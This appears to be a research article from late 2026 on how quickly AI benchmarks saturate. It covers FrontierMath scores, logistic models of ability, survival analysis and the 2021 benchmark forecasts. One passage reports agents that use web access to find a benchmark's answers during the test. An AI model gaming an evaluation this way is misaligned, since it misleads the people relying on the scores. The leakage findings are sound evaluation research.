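The 2% from November 2024 is for the original benchmark, which became Tiers 1 to 3, before Tier 4 existed. The 40.7% from the end of 2025 is also for Tiers 1 to 3. It matches 118 of their 290 problems, whereas the closest possible scores on Tier 4's 48 problems are 39.6% (19 solved) and 41.7% (20 solved). Stanford HAI reports a best Tier 4 score of 31.3% at the end of 2025, which is 15 of 48.

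*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports the 94% without naming a tier. The figure is almost certainly for Tiers 1 to 3, because Todd presents it as the continuation of a series that stood at 40% at the end of 2025, which matches Tiers 1 to 3 and not Tier 4. The percentage alone doesn't identify the tier, since 273 of 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 45 of 48 in Tier 4 both round to 94%.

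| Date | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | – |
| Autumn 2025 | 29% (GPT-5) | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | 31.3% |
| Early 2026 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| September 2026 | 94% | – |

The Tier 4 score for GPT-5 Pro is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and both scores for GPT-5.4 Pro are from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The table leaves out OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for it in December 2024, one month after the benchmark's release, but the public version scored only 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. No model reached 24% in Epoch's tests until GPT-5 in August. The jump from 2% to 24% therefore took one month by OpenAI's figure, or nine months by Epoch's.

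OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it, including the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. If its models had learned these solutions, they should do worse on the problems Epoch withholds from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on the withheld problems in Tiers 1 to 3, 42% against 52% on the rest, but higher on those in Tier 4, 55% against 25%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results give no good evidence that access raised the scores, though groups this small could hide a modest effect.

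In the autumn of 2025 there were reasons to expect Tiers 1 to 3 to last much longer than they did. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that GPT-5, given 32 attempts at every problem, solved 29% on an average attempt and 46% at least once. Each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before, and the last added only 1.5 points. All the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57% of the problems. The best score reached 94% within a year, so newer models must have solved at least about 86% of the problems that no earlier model had solved. Epoch's experiment measured what the models of the time could solve, which was far below the highest score possible on the benchmark.

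### Benchmarks that lasted longer

Some benchmarks have lasted much longer. The original ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles from 2019 in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids, lasted five years, until o3 scored 87.5% with a very large computing budget in December 2024. Its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025, but a version of Google's Gemini 3 had already scored 84.6% on it by February 2026.

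WebArena, released in July 2023, has 812 tasks in which an AI agent has to find information or change settings on realistic websites. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from about 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026, still below the human baseline of 78.2% after about 30 months. AI systems had by then caught up with people on OSWorld, which tests similar skills and came out nine months later. Scores on GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks involving web searches and files, rose from about 20% to 74.5% between January and September 2025, but people score 92%.

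Scores on some professional benchmarks have barely moved. TaxEval has over 1,500 questions about tax, and responses are marked on both the answer and the reasoning. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 74.5%, and the best model in early 2026 scored 77.1%. That 2.6-point gain in over a year is within the noise for a test of that size. GPQA Diamond's best score rose by about 30 points in the same period. The 15 best models on TaxEval are within about three points of each other, so progress may have stalled far below the ceiling. The benchmark could equally be saturated, if its marking scheme rejects about a fifth of good answers. The tests in SWE-bench Verified sometimes reject good answers in this way.

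Benchmarks that involve seeing or moving have also lasted. On ClockBench, which tests reading the time from pictures of clocks, people score about 90% and the best model scored 50.6% in March 2026. In a 2025 contest on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household chores, the winning robot system fully completed 12.4% of the tasks.

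## Why do scores stay low and then rise quickly?

A benchmark's scores can rise quickly even when AI systems improve steadily, because its tasks usually cover a narrow range of difficulty compared with the range that AI systems cross in a few years. A system that is too weak for one task is then too weak for most of them, and a moderately better system can do nearly all of them. New training methods, tools, optimisation for a particular benchmark and leaked test questions can make scores rise even faster.

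### From single tasks to an S-shaped curve

Scores can stay low and then rise quickly even when ability grows steadily. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, with difficulties spread evenly from 50 to 60 on some scale, and a system solves every task whose difficulty is below its ability. If the best system starts with an ability of 30 and gains 5 a year, the score stays at 0% for four years and then rises to 100% over the next two.

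If the difficulties ran from 40 to 80 instead, the score would leave zero after two years and take eight more to reach 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for benchmark designers. A set of 1,000 questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences in ability, but only within a narrow range. Spreading the same number of questions over a wide range keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but makes its results noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

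Real systems fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones. Item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use, therefore gives each system a probability of solving each task. This probability depends on the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal and rises along an S-shaped "logistic" curve as ability increases. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if all the questions in a benchmark are equally difficult, the expected score follows the same curve. If their difficulties vary, the curve stretches over a wider range of ability.

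Scores can also rise unevenly because a benchmark's questions are unevenly spread in difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of each question in 25 popular benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the benchmark's difficulty range to be evenly spread. Some benchmarks also had wide gaps in difficulty with no questions. A score may hardly change while models improve across such a gap, then jump when they reach the next cluster of questions.

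### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. In their model, a system with ability C gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D and steepness α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The score is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The steepness is higher when the benchmark's tasks are closer together in difficulty.

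Nobody can observe these three quantities directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores covering 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. This works because the models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If two models were tested on the same benchmark, the one with the higher score is probably more capable. If one model was tested on two benchmarks, the benchmark with the lower score is probably harder. Chains of these comparisons connect an old model to a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

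The units are arbitrary, since adding 1 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, nor would doubling them all and halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

The model includes no dates, but the abilities of the best systems rise in roughly a straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's growth is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

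### How long does the climb take?

The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Applying this to the formula above gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

so the log-odds rise in a straight line as ability grows. They are −2.20 at a score of 10% and +2.20 at 90%, a difference of 4.39. If ability grows by g units a year, the log-odds grow by α × g a year, and therefore

years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (α × g)

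If the steepness is 4, for example, and growth is 0.55 units a year, the climb takes 4.39 / (4 × 0.55), or about two years. If growth doubles, the climb takes about one year. The benchmark's difficulty doesn't appear in the formula, so making every task harder by the same amount delays the climb without slowing it down.

Ho and colleagues found that growth in AI ability nearly doubled in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, which would cut the climb from 3.1 years to 1.6 at the same steepness. Their method is unreliable by itself, because it also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes a similar, smaller change later in 2024 in another measure of AI ability.

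Real benchmarks differ greatly in steepness. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the steepness of two benchmarks on the scale of its capabilities index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on that index and GPT-5 has 150. A steepness of 4 on Ho and colleagues' scale is about 0.17 on Epoch's, which is between the values for the two benchmarks. The last two columns use the formula with the growth rates for non-reasoning and reasoning models.

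| Benchmark | Steepness | 10% to 90% at 6 points a year | 10% to 90% at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) | 0.08 | 9 years | 4 years |
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 0.21 | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |

Growth may have picked up again since. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's index, put the best score at 174 in November 2026, about six points above the trend Epoch fitted to data up to September. Epoch has refitted the index in the meantime, which can move scores by a few points.

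A different measure of ability gives a similar estimate of how long scores take to climb. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), doubling the length of a task typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If a benchmark's tasks are all the same length, the time horizon must therefore double about 7.3 times for the score to rise from 10% to 90%. METR found that time horizons were doubling every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and software. At four months per doubling, the rise takes about two and a half years.

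### Why early progress is hard to see

A rise from 2% to 4% requires almost as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial by comparison. The first increases the log-odds by 0.71 (from −3.89 to −3.18), and the second increases them by 0.81 (from −2.20 to −1.39).

The next table shows the illustrative benchmark's score over time, starting at 2%, with a steepness of 4 and ability growing by 0.55 units a year.

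| Months since release | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.89 | 2.0% |
| 6 | −2.79 | 5.8% |
| 12 | −1.69 | 15.6% |
| 18 | −0.59 | 35.6% |
| 24 | 0.51 | 62.4% |
| 30 | 1.61 | 83.3% |
| 36 | 2.71 | 93.8% |

In the model, the log-odds rise by 1.1 every six months. This raises the score by 4 points in the first six months and 27 in the fourth six months. At the pace of the first six months, the score would take over eleven years to reach 90%, but it takes less than three.

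Converting scores to log-odds makes early progress visible, but it also magnifies noise. On a test with 290 problems, like Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, going from 2% to 4% means solving about 12 problems instead of 6. The gap between two independent scores at this level has to be about 2.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the rise could be luck. Ho and colleagues think their model overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores are on the flat part of the curve.

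Scores near the top of the curve are just as uninformative. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 would place a model at 161.6 on Epoch's index, give or take 0.75, and that a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

Multiple-choice scores need to be adjusted for guessing before this conversion. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so 25% becomes zero and the range from 25% to 100% is rescaled to run from 0% to 100%. This adjustment turns GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU into about 25%.

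### Does one number describe a model's ability?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single ability score is a simplification. For example, Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. The single-score model still predicts benchmark scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

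*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that benchmark scores have no natural units, so the shape of a curve may depend more on the choice of tasks than on AI progress. If 60 of 300 FrontierMath problems depend on the same missing skill, learning that skill would raise a model's score by 20 percentage points at once, without a comparable jump in its general mathematical ability. Combining many benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve this, because they may share the same biases. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that the scale used for an underlying ability is also a choice, so "steady growth" means steady on the chosen scale.

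The best evidence that Ho and colleagues' scale is useful is that it is closely related to time horizons, which have a natural unit. Each year's growth of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. But METR also measures time horizons on benchmark tasks, so this only partly answers the objection.

Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as a logistic curve, so the data don't prove that the curve is logistic. Both shapes produce a low stretch followed by a fast rise. With the straight line, however, a system scores zero until its ability reaches a certain level, so low scores would give much less warning of the rise.

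FrontierMath scores rose unevenly, even when measured in log-odds. The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from −3.9 in November 2024 to 0 in March 2026 and 2.8 in September 2026, so about 40% of the gain came in the last six months. Steady growth in ability explains the general shape of the rise, but not why it sped up so much at the end.

### New training methods

Reasoning models are the best-documented cause of faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of growth curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

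The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, so the four-year climb in the table above may be too short. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. However, the analysis had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever scored well. Several changes came at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so Epoch could not separate their effects.

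How much a gain in ability raises a benchmark score depends on the starting score. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's R1 is 6.6 points above V3, the model it was built on. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gain of that size would raise a score of 20% to 50%, but a score of 1% only to 4%.

### Tools

A single obstacle can hold back scores on many tasks at once. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a model that clicked more accurately could have scored higher on a large share of the tasks without planning or reasoning any better. METR suggests that inaccurate clicking helps explain why models did so poorly at computer use, but notes that they also did badly on WebArena, where they could work from a page's underlying code. Clicking was therefore probably not the only problem.

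*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that use web access to find a benchmark's answers during the test, which inflates their scores even if the answers were never in their training data.

### Optimising for a benchmark

A developer can train a model on a benchmark's answer format, or on problems similar to its test questions, without using the questions themselves. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which a major developer had reported a score with those on which none had. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This broad average could hide strong optimisation for a few prominent benchmarks.

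More targeted experiments show larger effects. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment that slightly changed 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updated their tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. In log-odds, these drops equal roughly three to five months of progress on the illustrative benchmark. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

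### Leaked test questions

A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites drops in accuracy of up to 8% on a newly written version of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. A model can also score well because the question contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of SWE-bench results which found that the problem report or its comments already contained the solution for about a third of the successful fixes.

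*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found more direct evidence in four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K this way.

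The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first of the four models to last. This drop may overstate the effect of the leaks they found, since ERNIE could have solved some of those questions anyway, but it also leaves out any questions the model had memorised and didn't write out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points and still averaged 76.5%, so a model can score well on these benchmarks with little help from leaks of this kind.

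## Is the time to saturation really getting shorter?

The time to saturation is probably getting shorter, but by less than a simple list of saturation times suggests. Such a list makes recent benchmarks look short-lived even if nothing has changed, because the ones that will last longest haven't saturated yet and so aren't on it. A fair test has to include those benchmarks, allow for how hard each one was at the start, and check whether AI progress itself has sped up.

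### A snapshot of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for features that go with saturation in 60 text benchmarks. Most came from the published reports of major AI developers, and a benchmark from that source had to appear in at least five reports. For each one, the researchers took the five best scores on a public leaderboard and calculated

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

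saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

One of their examples is MATH-500, the 500-question sample of MATH. The best score was 99.2%, from o3, and the fifth-best was 98.2%, from Claude Opus 4. The usual standard error would use 500 as the sample size, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root, about 22.4, so that benchmarks with huge test sets don't dominate the results. The standard error of the gap is then √((0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4), or 3.4 points. The 1-point gap gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92, which is very high.

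If the formula used all 500 questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points, R would be 1.40 and the index would be 0.14, which counts as low. The label therefore depends heavily on how many questions the formula uses, even though the gap is not statistically significant in either case. Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on all 60 benchmarks. The ranking hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

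With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among those less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those over 60 months old. This trend was not significant. Even if the 60 benchmarks were split equally between these two age groups, the 11.6-point difference would have a standard error of about 13 points. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that also accounted for test size, citations, language, answer format and other features.

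The regression also associated larger test sets with less saturation, but the formula for the saturation index partly guarantees this. If the top five scores span 4 points around 80%, the index is 0.92 for a test with 250 questions and 0.61 for one with 10,000. A larger test separates close scores better, but scores may reach its ceiling just as soon as they would on a smaller test.

Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues call it a myth in their conference slides that private test sets protect against saturation. "Myth" is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time.

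The number of citations made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for age. This is some evidence that fame doesn't speed up saturation, though nearly all the benchmarks in the sample were well known.

### Why the snapshot doesn't measure time

The index can be high at almost any score, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. A benchmark with 1,000 questions would get 0.97 if its top five models scored between 39% and 41%. On some of the 29 "saturated" benchmarks, progress may therefore only have stalled. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the five best scores in the study ran from 82.9% to 87.7%, giving an index of 0.88. The best score later rose to 93%.

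A snapshot also shows only whether a benchmark was saturated on one date, not how long saturation took. Older benchmarks have had more time to saturate, so more of them should be saturated even if the time to saturation has never changed.

The age trend is surprisingly weak. If the younger group was one year old on average and the older group six, and 43% of the remaining benchmarks saturated each year, about 97% of the older group would be saturated. The actual figure is 54.5%. Newer benchmarks may be saturating faster than the old ones did. But the same pattern could arise if some benchmarks are much harder than others, so that the easy ones saturate early and the rest last for many years. Developers also drop saturated benchmarks from their reports, so the old ones they still include may be unusually durable. The snapshot isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

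### The benchmarks that haven't saturated yet

A list of saturation dates does measure time, but like the Dynabench chart, it can include a benchmark released a year ago only if that benchmark saturated within a year. Statisticians call this problem censoring, because the data end before some benchmarks have saturated.

Suppose researchers release 20 benchmarks every January. Of each year's 20, four saturate after one year, four after two years, and so on up to five years. The true average time to saturation is always 36 months. Someone who collects the data at the start of January 2026 finds the following.

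| Released in January | Saturated so far | Their average time to saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 of 20 | 36 months |
| 2022 | 16 of 20 | 30 months |
| 2023 | 12 of 20 | 24 months |
| 2024 | 8 of 20 | 18 months |
| 2025 | 4 of 20 | 12 months |

The average falls by two thirds, even though benchmarks last exactly as long as before. Treating the unsaturated benchmarks as saturated on the day of the count doesn't fix this, because the 2025 average would still be 12 months.

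Survival analysis solves this problem. Medical researchers developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive. An unsaturated benchmark stays in the calculation for as long as its history is known, then drops out without being counted as saturated.

In the example, all 100 benchmarks have been out for at least 12 months, and 20 saturated at that point, so 80% survived (remained unsaturated). Of those 80, 16 came out in 2025, and we exclude them from the next step because their second-year results aren't known yet. Of the other 64, 16 saturated at 24 months, so 75% survived, and 75% of 80% is 60%. The same steps give 40% after 36 months, 20% after 48 and none after 60, which are the true figures. This method is called the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

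We can look for a trend by comparing older and newer benchmarks at the same age. In the example, 20% of every year's benchmarks saturated within 12 months, so there is no trend. For this method, we have to assume that benchmarks with incomplete histories would have continued like the others. The results can be misleading if developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark because it is nearly saturated or because their models do badly on it.

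The real record is small, but we can apply the same method to ten well-known benchmarks by counting each as saturated once its best score reaches 90%. The three released in 2020 and 2021 (MMLU, MATH and HumanEval) took 34 to 42 months. The other seven came out between July 2023 and January 2025. Three of these, Cybench, FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, reached 90% after an average of about 21 months. The remaining four were still below 90% at their last dated scores, 15 to 30 months after release.

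Including those four raises the newer group's estimated median to 24 months, compared with 39 for the older group. The newer benchmarks still seem to saturate sooner, but a log-rank test gives about a one in ten chance of seeing a difference this large if the two groups last equally long.

The estimates also depend on which benchmarks are included. MathQA and XTREME, from 2019 and 2020, were far from saturated in 2023, so including them would raise the estimate for the older group. ClockBench and BEHAVIOR-1K would do the same for the newer group. As with the Dynabench chart, drawing the list from famous cases probably makes the time to saturation look too short for both groups.

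### Different starting points

Benchmarks also differ in how far their scores have to rise to reach saturation. Measuring progress in log-odds accounts for this. It also reduces the problem of censoring, since we can calculate a rate of progress for a benchmark that hasn't saturated.

| Benchmark | Released | Rise in best score | Months | Log-odds gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 48.9% to 90.0% | 39 | 0.8 |
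| MATH | Mar 2021 | 6.9% to 94.8% | 42 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Jul 2021 | 28.8% to 90.2% | 34 | 1.1 |
| WebArena | Jul 2023 | 15% to 74.3% | 30 | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 42% to 93% | 25 | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | 12% to 75% | 23 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33% to 87.6% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Cybench | Aug 2024 | 15% to 93% | 18 | 2.9 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | 2% to 94% | 22 | 3.6 |
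| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 9% to 50% | 15 | 1.9 |

The rates for MMLU and GPQA Diamond are adjusted for guessing. The median rate is 1.1 for the three older benchmarks and 1.7 for the seven newer ones, so scores on the newer ones typically rose about 1.5 times as fast.

Faster growth in ability is only one possible reason. The newer benchmarks may cover a narrower range of difficulty. FrontierMath's rate is also uncertain because its starting score was low. If the true starting score was 4%, the rate would be 3.2.

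### Has AI progress itself sped up?

Measures that combine many tests depend less on the quirks of any one benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, which would roughly halve the time scores take to rise by a given amount.

The rise was uneven. In Epoch AI's data, the best score went up by 7 points in the year to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, but by only 1.5 in the next 13 months. It then rose by 19.5 points in the year to April 2025, and another 7 in the seven months to November 2025. The acceleration looks so large partly because it followed an unusually slow period. Exactly how slow that period was is uncertain, because GPT-4's 2023 score could be anywhere from 115 to 133. Epoch AI advises caution with all its estimates from before 2023.

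More frequent model releases can look like faster progress, because each new record appears sooner. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with four ways of choosing and spacing the models, including one that fills the gaps between releases with straight lines, and found acceleration each time. But several accelerating curves fitted about equally well, so the exact size of the acceleration is unclear.

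The best score rose by about 20 more points in the year to November 2026. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a switch to a new statistical method that month.

METR's time horizons also suggest that benchmarks are saturating faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If a benchmark's tasks are all equally long, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes 7.3 doublings, which would take 51 months at the old pace and 26 at the new one.

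METR estimates how long a task takes people mainly by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much errors in these times matter. The errors could make every model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and recent models have improved even faster than METR's figures suggest.

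#### The case for a slowdown

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fitted a coming plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Growth on this curve was fastest in June 2025 and slowed after that.

A curve of this type is at half its final height when growth is fastest. Time horizons were then about two hours (o3's was about 110 minutes in April and GPT-5's about 137 in August), so the curve implied a limit of roughly four hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records a warning from May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because METR's tasks were too short. The later figure of 27 hours is almost seven times the implied limit. METR had objected to such fits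 because, while growth still looks exponential, small changes in the data can produce very different limits.

Ge and colleagues offered the curve as a competing hypothesis rather than a firm forecast, and part of their argument still holds. They showed mathematically that several technologies that each grow quickly and then level off can together produce nearly exponential growth. On this view, reasoning training took over as earlier methods leveled off, and progress will slow if nothing takes over from it. The record since 2024 can't rule that out.

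#### Another acceleration since late 2025?

Progress may have sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information from the company. Its main finding, as reported in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is that AI capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before. METR measured this with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR thinks the use of AI to do AI research is now the main reason for the faster pace.

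The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The estimate covers a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right and applies to other developers too, a time to saturation based on 2024 and 2025 is already too long.

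#### Which benchmarks does this apply to?

The objection that scales of AI ability are arbitrary also applies to claims of acceleration, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Measuring time to saturation partly avoids this problem, because the number of months from a benchmark's release to a score of 90% is the same on any scale of ability. That number still depends on which benchmarks people choose to build.

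The evidence suggests that the time to saturation has fallen from over three years to about two for prominent benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with most of the drop after early 2024. It does not establish a steady trend going back to MNIST. It also does not show that saturation has sped up in areas where answers are harder to check automatically, because METR's tasks and most of the evidence in Epoch AI's analysis come from programming and mathematics.

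## How did the forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 turn out?

In 2021, forecasters badly underestimated how fast scores on MATH and MMLU would rise. Forecasts made in 2022 were more accurate, but most were still too low. The evidence comes mainly from a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind and from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was larger and covered many subjects besides AI.

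### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had released MATH, commissioned the Hypermind contest in the summer of 2021. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise actions in short videos, and a version of the image benchmark CIFAR-10 that tests robustness to slight changes made to each picture to fool the model.

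| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) | Difference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.6 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.2 |

The MMLU figure in the last column is adjusted for guessing. The forecasters were about 15 months behind on MATH and eight months behind on MMLU, based on the average pace at which scores on each benchmark rose to 90%. But they were slightly too optimistic about robustness.

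Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, reports that the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The results on MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 95th percentile. If the forecasts had been accurate, two such results out of four would be rare, even though better language models tend to raise both scores.

In their longer-range predictions, the forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach 52% in June 2025. It came within two points of that three years earlier, in June 2022.

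DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021, according to a list of results in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). That was already above the forecast for June 2022, and the forecasting contest had stopped taking entries only about ten weeks before Gopher's result.

### Were the forecasters careless?

The forecasters had little financial reason to work hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $80 per participant, and forecasts for the later years paid more than those for the first. Hypermind's interface also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities on some questions. But two other forecasts suggest that neither problem explains the miss on MATH.

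Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and published the predictions, had one of the best records in the field. As of early 2024, Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists Lifland as the top forecaster of all time on INFER. Lifland later called the MATH prediction "quite poor" and estimated a 90% chance that a score of 50.3% would have been above the 95th percentile of the forecast even with a more flexible interface.

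Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They used software that put no limits on their distribution. Their forecast was also far too low, giving a 75% chance that the best score would still be below about 50%. Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, so these two checks may not be independent.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters had, and thought most machine-learning researchers' predictions would have been less accurate than his. Someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But Planned Obsolescence found no advance predictions from other researchers, so the comparison with them relies on Steinhardt's impressions of his colleagues.

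The forecasters also had little data, which was a reason to give wide distributions. Few researchers had tried MATH by mid-2021, and the available scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Scores had already jumped suddenly on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

### One paper on the last day

The MATH result came from a single paper. Google published Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics and science, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Until then the best score had been about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

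Luck therefore partly explains the size of the first-year miss, but it doesn't explain why the forecasters underestimated progress on MATH. They had expected scores of 21% in June 2023 and 31% in June 2024, and Minerva had already passed both.

Minerva combined several improvements, which Steinhardt described in his 2022 post. Google started with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on mathematical and technical text. Earlier collections of web text had often left out formulas, but Google kept them. The model also wrote out its working before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

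Finally, Minerva answered each problem many times, and the researchers took the most common answer. This helps because wrong attempts tend to produce different answers, while correct ones agree. Voting raised the score by almost 17 points from about 33%, which was already far above what the forecasters thought plausible.

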